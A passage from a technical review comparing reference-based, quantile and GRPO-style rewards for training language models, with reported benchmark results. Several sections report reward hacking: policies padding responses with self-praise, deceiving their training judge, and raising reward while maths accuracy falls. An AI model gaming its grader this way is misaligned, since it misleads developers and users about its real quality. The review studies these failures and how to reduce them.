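| Win probability after | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Increase | 0.23 | 0.03 |

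The improvement raises the reward about eight times as much on the even prompt as on the other. A gain of about 1.2 units on the even prompt and none on the other would raise the benchmark average by the same 0.13, so the average doesn't show which of the two happened.

A developer could reduce such differences by choosing references that are about equally hard to beat on every prompt.

### Does a steadier reference help?

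Xu and colleagues tested this in Pairwise-RL by changing how they chose the stored references. The starting model wrote n responses to each prompt, and a pointwise scorer picked the best or worst as the reference. They trained a small in-house model with each set of references:

| Ability | Worst of 5 | Single sample | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 15 | Best of 30 | Best of 40 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
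| Reasoning | 40.6 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| Maths | 36.2 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| Coding | 16.6 | 18.6 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Knowledge | 57.3 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| Language | 59.5 | 57.7 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Instruction following | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 39.8 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
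| Overall | 40.1 | 39.2 | 40.7 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |

Better references mostly led to better policies, up to references chosen as the best of 30 candidates. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline after that to the scorer, which is more likely to pick a response with a mistakenly high score when there are more candidates.

Surprisingly, the worst of five responses made a better reference than a single sample. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reference's quality should be consistent across prompts as well as high. A single sample may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, which changes what a given win probability means. They measured consistency by how much the references' win rates varied between prompts, and found that policies tended to be worse when the win rates varied more.

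Simple probability supports part of this explanation. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the model's responses, so its percentile has a standard deviation of 29 points. If the scorer ranks responses correctly, the standard deviation is 14 points for the worst or best of five samples and 3 points for the best of 30.

Variation in reference quality could affect training even though Pairwise-RL's value function takes the reference as input. The value function can learn to predict a lower reward against a strong reference, but it can't correct for the win probability becoming less sensitive to response quality when the reference is much stronger or weaker than the policy. With only one sampled reference per prompt, chance therefore partly determines which prompts influence training most.

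The evidence for steadiness is weak, however. Among the best-of-n references, quality and steadiness improve together, so only the comparison between the worst of five and a single sample separates the two effects. Those references differ by 0.9 points, with no error bars, and the single sample did better on three of the six abilities, including coding, where it had the highest score in the table. One scorer also chose all the references, so the peak might not be at 30 with a different scorer.

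When the reference is the best of 30 responses, it ranks about equally high among the starting model's responses on every prompt, but its quality varies. If the starting model can't solve a problem, its best attempt out of 30 may still be wrong.

### A separate standard for each prompt

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use an estimated score as the standard, instead of the score of one sampled response. Their reward is

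u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is a reference value for the prompt. For helpfulness, this is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, which they estimate by training one model to predict the mean of a prompt's scores and another to predict their standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean.

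The logarithm comes from the goal of training the policy to write what the starting model would write if it produced only good responses, meaning ones that would beat the reference. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by the probability that the response is good, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Training to maximize u with a KL penalty of weight γ ideally multiplies each probability by e^(u/γ) instead. With γ equal to 1, the two policies match when u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

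The log-sigmoid reward flattens for responses that score above the reference, so it barely separates two responses with win probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With raw scores as the reward and γ equal to 1, training would multiply the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by about ten. With the log-sigmoid reward, it would multiply that ratio by only 1.01.

Both the centring and the log-sigmoid are necessary. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues only subtracted the reference value, the results didn't change, because subtracting the same value from all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the best policy. They also tried applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores, and the results were worse than with ordinary training. Raw scores include each prompt's arbitrary offset, so the reward levelled off too early on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

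The transformation also makes it easier to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, and another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw log-odds add up to 4.39 for both responses. Adding the log probabilities instead favours the first response because, if the two judgements are independent, it has a 0.81 chance of beating both references, compared with 0.45 for the second.

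A reward of log 0.5 now marks the same percentile on every prompt, but the meaning of a given distance from that percentile still depends on how widely scores are spread on the prompt. A response that scores one unit above the 85th percentile may be the best of a thousand on one prompt and only slightly above average for the top 15 per cent on another.

### Ranking a response among the reference policy's responses

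The scale of the scores doesn't matter if the reward depends only on rank. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a calibrated reward as the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the new response, with ties counting half. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, or QRPO (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), uses almost the same quantity but counts ties in full. If a new answer to the bread question scores higher than 85 of 100 responses from the reference policy, its quantile is 0.85.

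The quantile doesn't change if you add a constant to all of a prompt's scores, double them, or transform them in any other way that keeps them in the same order. The transformation can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Why quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt

If scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

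To prove this, fix a prompt and let R be the score of a random response from the reference policy. Let F(t) be the probability that R is at most t, so the response's quantile is F(R). Choose any u between 0 and 1. Because scores are continuous, F rises from 0 to 1 without jumps, so it equals u at some score. Let t be the highest such score.

If R is at most t, then F(R) is at most u, because F never decreases. If R is greater than t, then F(R) is greater than u, because t is the highest score at which F equals u. Therefore

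P(F(R) ≤ u) = P(R ≤ t) = F(t) = u.

This is the definition of a uniform distribution. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of F, so the result holds for every prompt, scorer and reference policy with continuous scores. On each prompt, the reference policy's average quantile is 0.5, and a tenth of its responses have quantiles above 0.9.

Matrenok and colleagues use this result to simplify training. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z usually requires a sum over every possible response to the prompt. With quantile rewards, Z is the average of e^(u/β) over u from 0 to 1, which is

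Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

on every prompt. QRPO can therefore train on single responses, whereas methods such as DPO compare two responses so that Z cancels. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy makes a response with a quantile of 1 ten times as probable as before, and a response with a quantile of 0.5 about a fifteenth as probable.

The result does not hold when answers tie. Suppose a checker gives correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and 30 per cent of the reference policy's answers are correct. *InfAlign*'s definition gives a correct answer a win probability of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35. QRPO's definition gives them 1 and 0.7. A judge that uses only a few distinct scores would cause similar problems.

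### How many reference responses does a quantile need?

A developer has to estimate each quantile from a sample of reference responses. Balashankar and colleagues use 100 per prompt. Their error bound implies at least a 95 per cent chance that every estimate on a prompt is within 0.14 of the true quantile. With 20 responses, the margin grows to 0.30.

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses. With only one, the estimated win probability is either 0 or 1, so it shows only whether the response beat that reference. One reference was often enough when a stronger model had written the training responses, because those responses would beat nearly all the references. When the reference policy had written them, adding references steadily improved the results.

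Generating and scoring the references takes extra computation, but the developer can do it once before training because the reference policy is fixed. The estimates stop being informative once responses from the policy being trained beat every stored reference. A response better than 99.9 per cent of the reference policy's output and one better than 99.99 per cent will usually both get an estimate of 1.

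### How different are score distributions in practice?

Balashankar and colleagues checked a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They picked 10 test prompts at random, sampled 100 responses to each from the reference policy, and plotted each response's score against its rank. If the scores already behaved like quantiles, the points would lie on a diagonal line. On most prompts they were far from it, and how far varied by prompt.

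The curves differ between prompts, so the same score can correspond to a different rank on each. The check used only 10 prompts and one reward model, so it can't establish how common or how large such differences are in general. Balashankar and colleagues call the curvature miscalibration, but a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still produce a curved line, because preference training doesn't require evenly spread scores.

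### What GRPO removes and what it leaves

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so it removes some of these differences without any stored references. If a prompt's rewards change from R to aR + c, where a > 0, subtracting the group's mean removes c and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes a. The table shows how several kinds of reward change when one prompt's scores, including those of its references, change.

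| Reward | Add a constant to the scores | Multiply them by a positive number | Stretch them unevenly, keeping their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Win probability or its logarithm | Same | Changes | Changes |
| GRPO advantage from raw scores | Same | Same | Changes |
| Quantile | Same | Same | Same |

Balashankar and colleagues found that GRPO and training on quantiles gave similar win rates for the same drift from the starting model when both methods used 100 responses per prompt. The main difference is that GRPO compares each response with responses from the policy being trained, while quantiles compare it with responses from a fixed policy. As the trained policy improves, its average quantile therefore rises above 0.5, whereas GRPO's advantages always average zero.

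The division has its strongest effect in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in these groups only the sign of the difference between the rewards remains.

Even after normalisation, some prompts have more influence than others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how much weight each prompt still has when rewards are 1 or 0. Their examples are maths problems with an answer key, but the algebra is the same for wins and losses against a reference.

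Let m be the share of a group's responses that win. The standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)), so each winner has an advantage of (1 − m)/s and each loser has −m/s. Averaged over the group, the winners contribute a total weight of m(1 − m)/s to the policy update, and the losers contribute the same weight in the opposite direction. Since m(1 − m) equals s², this weight is s. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its weight is s².

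| Share of wins | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

In GRPO, a prompt where half the responses win therefore has about 2.3 times the weight of one where 95 per cent win. In Dr. GRPO, it has about 5.3 times the weight. The actual update also depends on how much the winning and losing responses differ.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes this effect as a change of objective. Training on unnormalised wins and losses maximises the average probability of winning, p. GRPO approximately maximises the average of arcsin(√p), so the same increase in p counts for more on prompts where p is near 0 or 1.

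*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) explains that a small group can give too low an advantage to a win on a hard prompt. Suppose the policy wins 5 per cent of the time. With the true mean and standard deviation, a win would have an advantage of 4.36. In a group of eight that contains a win, the observed share of wins is at least one in eight, so the advantage is at most 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this underestimate.

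Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the reweighting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise the share of training spent on problems that the model solved less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time. With very large groups, that share would rise from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. In a simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent.

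The simulation also suggested that the division helps with hard problems. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so learning one problem could not help or harm another, whereas in a language model it can.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference in a small test with a real model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school maths problems for 80 steps. Dropping the division and changing how the loss adjusts for length together raised accuracy by 0.003 on one run and 0.018 on another, about as much as accuracy varied between runs. The effect could be larger in longer training, when more prompts have success rates near 0 or 1.

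### Equal ranks can hide unequal improvements

Quantiles can be compared across prompts as ranks. On every prompt, a quantile of 0.9 means that the response scores higher than 90 per cent of the reference policy's responses, but how much higher can vary from prompt to prompt.

Suppose the reference policy answers the bread question almost equally well every time, but only sometimes writes working code for a harder request. The same 0.4 rise in quantile, from the 50th to the 90th percentile, may change only a few words of the bread answer but turn a broken program into a working one.

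Averaging win probabilities over several references keeps some of this information. Suppose the references' scores are evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1 on one prompt and between −4 and 4 on another. A response that scores the same as the best reference has a quantile of 1 on both prompts, but its average win probability under Bradley–Terry is 0.52 on the first and 0.91 on the second.

Treating all ranks alike also affects how much training changes the policy on each prompt. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, with continuous scores, the ideal policy trained on quantiles has the same KL divergence from the reference policy on every prompt. With β at 0.1, their formula gives a divergence of about 1.3 and an average quantile of 0.90. Training therefore changes the policy's answers about bread as much as its code, although users would gain far more from better code.

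To compare the quality of responses to different prompts, a scorer needs information that connects the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training reward models on HelpSteer ratings. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the differences between its responses' ratings, while another learned only the differences. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the version that learned the averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, but it was slightly less accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3 against 76.1 per cent).

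*WildReward* (2026) gets such information from users' reactions in real conversations. It trains a reward model to place responses from all prompts on one ordered scale of satisfaction. In its tests, this model ranked satisfactory responses above unsatisfactory ones across different prompts better than conventional reward models did.

### Does saturation move effort to the prompts that need it?

Unequal rewards for equal improvements may be an advantage. Xu and colleagues welcome saturation because it shifts training towards prompts where the outcome is still close. They believe this also reduces reward hacking, because the policy gains less from raising rewards that are already high.

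The two-prompt example supports the first part of this argument, but a third prompt, where the policy starts three units behind, reveals a problem. The table shows how much a one-unit improvement adds to each kind of reward. The last row uses 2 arcsin(√p), which Bay and Yearick give as GRPO's approximate goal when groups are large and each reward is a win or a loss. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

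| Reward | From 3 behind to 2 behind | From level to 1 ahead | From 3 ahead to 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win probability | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Logarithm of win probability | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| GRPO with wins and losses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Win probability, p, shifts training effort towards prompts where the policy's response and the reference are closely matched, which aren't necessarily the prompts with the worst answers. Because p(1 − p) is symmetric, a prompt loses influence when the policy is far behind, just as it does when the policy is far ahead. Using the logarithm of p does shift effort towards the prompts where the policy is furthest behind, since it gives the most credit for improvement there.

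Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found signs of this shift. They compared two policies that had drifted about equally far from the starting model, one trained on the log-sigmoid reward and the other on raw scores. The log-sigmoid policy wrote fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. It also relied less on habits that raised its scores, such as formatting answers as lists.

A response can beat the reference without solving the prompt. If the reference to a maths problem is nonsense, a well-organised wrong answer may win with probability 0.95, and training will then do little more to correct it. Training may do more to change a cover letter that is already excellent, because its reference is excellent too. Saturation can therefore focus training on the prompts that need it only if the references are of a similar standard across prompts.

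With win-or-loss rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the extra weight on close contests but doesn't remove it. In the table, the gain on the even prompt counts 2.8 times as much as the gain on the prompt where the policy is ahead, compared with 7.9 times for the win probability itself.

Xu and colleagues report less reward hacking with Pairwise-RL than with ordinary PPO, but the two methods also use different graders, and only Pairwise-RL compares responses with references. Rerunning Pairwise-RL with the same grader and references, but with log-odds as the reward, would show how much of the improvement comes from saturation.

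## Does training against a reference produce better models?

Models trained to beat a reference response have mostly scored a little higher than models trained on pointwise scores. Most of these comparisons changed both the judge and the reward, so the reference may explain only part of the improvement. In the closest test that used a single judge, the reference also helped, but a pointwise reward with a checklist for each prompt did just as well.

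### Pairwise-RL and ordinary PPO

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with Pairwise-RL and compared it with one trained with ordinary PPO and a pointwise scorer. On their internal tests, the Pairwise-RL model scored 52.3 overall, compared with 50.9 for the PPO model. It scored higher on six of the seven abilities, with the largest leads on language tasks (48.2 against 45.2), long texts (73.1 against 70.6) and reasoning (51.1 against 48.7), and slightly lower on the seventh, science and maths.

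They also ran eight public tests:

| Test | What it covers | PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| KOR-Bench | Reasoning with unfamiliar rules | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 84.3 | 86.7 |
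| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 52.1 | 55.1 |

The average gain is 1.1 points. All eight tests use an answer key or a program for scoring, so a policy can't do well on them just by writing what a judge rates highly. But the paper gives no error bars, and some of the differences are small in absolute terms. IFEval has a little over 500 prompts, so a gain of 2.4 points means about a dozen more correct responses.

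Xu and colleagues credit the more accurate judge for the gains in instruction following and language tasks. They attribute the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, which they say comes from comparing each response with a reference. Their experiment can't separate these causes, because the judge, the reward and the value function's input all changed at once.

Another run could have isolated the effect of the reference by keeping the PPO run's judge and converting its pointwise scores into a probability that the response beats the reference.

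The choice of reference may also matter as much as the choice of method. In the paper's tests on a smaller model, the best and worst sets of references differed by 2.5 points overall, more than the 1.4 points between Pairwise-RL and PPO on the large model. This comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that poorly chosen references could cancel the gain.

### Writing-Zero and its rival

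Jia and colleagues tested BRPO on two starting models. They trained Writing-Zero from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no fine-tuning, and Writing-R1 from an in-house model that could already follow instructions. They also trained a comparison model from each starting model, using GRPO and a pointwise scorer.

| Starting model | Training | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
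| Qwen3-32B-Base | Pointwise scorer, GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model | Pointwise scorer, GRPO | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests rank the methods differently. Jia and colleagues trust their own test and attribute the rival model's 8.87 on WritingBench to reward hacking. They saw its responses become largely unreadable during training, yet it scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, a leading model at the time, which got 8.55. Their explanation is therefore believable for the first pair of models. It is less convincing for the second pair, where the model trained with the pointwise scorer also did better on WritingBench but the paper reports no unreadable responses.

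The in-house test also has a weakness. Its scores come from a pointwise scorer that Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences between earlier responses to the same 211 prompts. They say its scores closely match human judgments but give no figure for the agreement.

Response lengths support the claim that Writing-Zero hacked its reward less. Its responses averaged 1,292 in length, compared with 1,872 for the rival (the paper gives no unit). The rival had learned to add explanations of how well it had met the user's request. These explanations averaged 417, or 22 per cent of the response, compared with 58, or 4 per cent, for Writing-Zero. The fine-tuned starting model averaged 125 before reinforcement learning.

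People compared only the second pair of models. On 166 prompts, they preferred Writing-R1 28 times and the other model 18 times, and judged the two equal on the remaining 120. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided cases would happen nearly one time in five. The evidence that BRPO improved the fine-tuned model at all is much stronger, since people preferred Writing-R1 47 times and the fine-tuned model it started from 13 times.

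### A less accurate judge and a better writer

The pairwise judge used to train Writing-Zero was less accurate than the pointwise scorer used to train the competing model. On 1,036 held-out pairs of creative writing, the judge agreed with the recorded preference 57.5 per cent of the time and the scorer 64.7 per cent. On 831 pairs of everyday writing, such as text messages and social media posts, the figures were 54.8 and 62.8 per cent.

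The scorer learned from about 200,000 pairs, while the judge's training drew on only about 10,000. Jia and colleagues also had to stop the judge's training early, because they were discarding prompts on which its sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong, and by the end this removed more than 95 per cent of prompts. These limits help explain the judge's low accuracy, but they don't explain why the model trained with it wrote better.

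One possible explanation is that accuracy counts all errors equally, while a model in training can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. Suppose 10 per cent of the held-out pairs contrast a good plain response with a worse one padded with self-praise. A scorer that always prefers the padded response but is right on 72 per cent of the other pairs has an accuracy of about 65 per cent. A judge that is right on 57.5 per cent of each kind of pair looks worse by this measure, even though it prefers the plain response to the padded one more often than not.

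In training, the policy can change how often each kind of pair occurs. Once half the comparisons are between padded and plain responses, the scorer's accuracy falls to 36 per cent, while the judge's stays at 57.5 per cent. The scorer rewards padding every time, whereas the judge's verdicts are noisy but still discourage padding over many comparisons.

This account fits the rival's long explanations. It also fits Writing-Zero's explanations, which stayed short even though references drawn from the policy's own responses do not stop padding from spreading.

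But the rewards differed as well as the judge. BRPO's rewards are win-or-loss, which limits what a response can gain by fooling the judge. Jia and colleagues could have tested the effect of these rewards separately by running BRPO with the pointwise scorer, giving +1 to each response that scored higher than the randomly chosen reference.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason why a reward's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a model. The paper took a perfectly accurate reward and shrank the differences between responses without changing their order. A policy trained on it did worse than policies trained on less accurate rewards, because nearly equal rewards give the policy little to learn from. This is unlikely to explain the rival's problems, since GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which enlarges small differences.

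### When the better judge is the worse trainer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied the gap between judges' accuracy and their training value more directly in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. All the judges compared pairs of stories, some answering immediately and others after reasoning.

At every step of their training, the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel, the algorithm drops the pair. Otherwise, DPO makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Each story serves as the reference for the other, so the training uses no fixed reference response.

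Raychev and colleagues trained a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes, and it was right on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They trained the smaller judges on the evaluator's verdicts and also used the evaluator to measure judge accuracy and policy quality, so a judge's accuracy means its agreement with the evaluator.

The judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the evaluator preferred the policies trained by the judges that answered at once. The average gap at the policies' best points was 126 on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for the gap was entirely above zero.

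Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3 per cent.

Judge quality still matters. Policies reached higher peak ratings with trained judges than with untrained judges, and larger judges mostly helped. For a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered immediately, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the policy's five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630.

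It also doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, because the judges that reasoned were trained differently. They learned by reinforcement learning, while the judges that answered without reasoning learned by imitating correct verdicts. The evaluator also answers without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen family as the judges, so it may share the preferences of the judges that did well. When a different Qwen model compared stories from the best policies, it preferred those from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

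A high rating could also hide a narrow style. One of the winning policies began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. A judge that reads only two stories at a time can't detect this repetition.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two judges from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They rewarded both only for correct verdicts, but gave the second a larger reward when its reasons matched those of human experts.

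The two judges gave correct verdicts about equally often during training, but the reasoning of the judge rewarded only for verdicts got worse. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. A policy trained with this judge scored 62.0 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, while a policy trained with the other judge scored 69.1. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping error ranges.

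On held-out data from JudgeBench, the judge rewarded for good reasons scored 82.0 per cent and the other scored 75.7 per cent. In this case, the better trainer could therefore be identified from accuracy on a difficult, unfamiliar test, but not from accuracy during training.

### Keeping the judge fixed

To isolate the effect of the reference, an experiment should use the same judge for both kinds of reward. Huang and colleagues come closest to this with two baselines for their own method, both judged by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one baseline, the judge scored each response on its own from 1 to 10. In the other, it compared each response with one from GPT-4o, and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Both baselines used the same prompts and the same version of GRPO.

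| Benchmark | Llama 8B, marked alone | Llama 8B, against reference | Qwen 8B, marked alone | Qwen 8B, against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38.9 | 45.5 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 35.0 | 43.2 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| WildBench | 13.5 | 25.5 | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| Arena-Hard v1 | 51.6 | 49.2 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 41.7 | 50.1 |
| CreativeWriting-v3 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 68.1 |
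| Average | 35.8 | 39.9 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Training against the reference raised the average by about 4 points for both models. Part of this gain comes from WildBench, whose scale runs from −100 to 100 instead of 0 to 100. Without WildBench, the gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points.

Response length seems to have contributed more to the AlpacaEval scores of the models trained on separate marks. Correcting for length lowered the score of the Qwen model trained on marks by 3.8 points, but raised the score of the one trained against the reference by 2.0.

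AlpacaEval, WildBench and Arena-Hard may favour the reference-trained models because they compare each response with one from a reference model, which resembles that training. CreativeWriting-v3 marks each response alone, and the models trained on separate marks did slightly better on it. But those models also did better on Arena-Hard v1, so the test format can't explain all the differences. Huang and colleagues report each method's best result, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

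Even when the same judge gives both rewards, they differ in more than whether the judge compares responses. With a reference, the judge also sees a capable model's answer to the same prompt, which may contain facts or ideas that the judge would otherwise miss. The two rewards also have different ranges, and this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a wider range produces larger advantages unless the developer rescales the marks.

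Another of their baselines suggests that the extra information is important. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and a judge used it to score each response on its own from 1 to 10. The averages were 40.1 for Llama and 67.1 for Qwen, slightly higher than with the GPT-4o reference. A pointwise reward can therefore match a reference-based one when the judge is given a description of what a good answer to that prompt should contain.

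In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges a strong model's answer only as a guide for choosing between two other responses. With answers from GPT-4o, the average accuracy of 11 judges rose from 73.7 to 79.1 per cent.

They then had two small models judge their own responses and trained them on the verdicts with DPO. Models trained on verdicts made with DeepSeek-V3's answers as references scored on average 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than those trained on verdicts made without references. Some of the benefit in Huang and colleagues' experiment may likewise come from letting the judge read GPT-4o's answer rather than from making responses compete with it.

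A developer who has a strong model's answers could also train the policy to copy them. Shi and colleagues found that copying alone beat DPO with a strong pointwise scorer. Huang and colleagues didn't train a model to copy the GPT-4o answers, so their results don't show that training a model to compete with those answers is the best use of them.

A reward can fail before training begins, whether it scores a response alone or compares it with a reference. *QUEST* (2026), which introduces a model that writes research reports, first had a judge score each report alone against a list of criteria, and about half the reports got close to full marks. It then compared each report with one from a stronger model, but the model's reports lost nearly every time, so neither reward was useful.

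### Pleasing the judge

A policy may beat its reference more often because it has learned what the judge scores highly. Evaluating it with another judge model may not reveal this, since judges can share the same weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a policy can learn to deceive its training judge in ways that also earn high scores on benchmarks with other judges.

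Results on judge-scored benchmarks, including those of Huang and colleagues, are therefore weaker evidence than Pairwise-RL's results on tests with answer keys. But those tests include little open-ended writing, which is where developers most need a judge. For writing, the human comparison of Writing-R1 with its rival is better evidence, though the result was close.

Developers can measure reward hacking directly on maths problems by hiding the answer key from the judge and using it only to check the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a policy that soon became better at maths than its judge. When the judge read one solution at a time, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 per cent.

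Giving the judge a critique of the solution as well helped. Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to write these critiques too, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level for much longer. The method depended on a word limit for the critiques. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer, and the judge rejected almost every solution because it favoured long texts.

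This result may not carry over to references, because a reference response, unlike a critique, doesn't point out the solution's errors. Adding a fixed reference to the same experiment would test Xu and colleagues' claim that comparing responses with such a reference reduces reward hacking.
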